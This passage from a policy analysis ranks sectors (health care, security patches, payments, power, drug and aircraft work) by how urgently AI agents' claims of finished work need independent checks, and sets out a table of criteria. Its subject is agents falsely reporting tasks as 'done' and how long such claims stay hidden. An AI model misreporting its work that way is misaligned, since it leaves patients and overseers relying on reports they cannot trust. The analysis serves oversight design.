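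But administrative work can have clinical consequences. At Intermountain Health, agents were already cancelling, rescheduling and confirming appointments. Cancelling the scan after a suspicious X-ray could be fatal, but the software may treat it as scheduling, the same as cancelling a routine check-up. Hospitals are least likely to have a second check on this kind of task.

Strict rules also don't guarantee compliance. The drug maker in Michigan shipped products without the required validation despite detailed regulations, and federal agencies under an emergency order reported vulnerable devices as patched. In both cases, an outside body found the errors by examining evidence.

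The objection is therefore right about where new rules would add most, but it is a better reason to rank tasks than to rank whole industries, because a lightly checked task in a heavily regulated field can be as exposed as any task outside that field.

### A provisional order

The ranking below is a judgment based on the four criteria, not a measurement. It gives extra weight to fields where agents are already in use, and it treats existing independent inspections as shortening the time a false claim can stay hidden.

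| Priority | Can anyone undo the harm? | How long can a false "done" stay hidden? | Does the work cross organisations? | Are agents already in use? | First check to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Health care follow-ups, medication changes and referrals | Often not | Months | Often | Yes, mainly for scheduling and other administration | Confirmation from the receiving organisation, then the result itself |
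| 2. Software updates and security patches | Stolen data cannot be recalled | Until an attack, or longer | Often, through suppliers and contractors | Yes for coding, less clear for patching | A separate scan against a fixed list of devices and versions |
| 3. Payments and procurement | Often, at a cost | Days to months | Almost always | Yes | Independent delivery records before payment |
| 4. Power and industrial control | Often not | Seconds to months | Sometimes | Unclear | An independent instrument and a test on site |
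| 5. Drug manufacture and aircraft maintenance | Often not | Briefly if the inspection takes place, otherwise until failure | Often, through contractors | Yes for some drug paperwork, unclear for aircraft | The existing second-person check, with records direct from the inspector |

Health care comes first because it meets all four criteria and because a booking or referral often has no independent check. Patches and payments are harder to rank, and a company that pays thousands of suppliers but runs few exposed devices could reasonably reverse their order.

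The fields in the two lowest places rank there because there is little evidence that they use agents and, for drugs and aircraft, because existing checks are strong. Their rank does not mean that the possible losses are smaller. If a power company allowed agents to switch live equipment, or an airline allowed an agent to do its inspector's job, that task should move to the top of the list before the agent started work.
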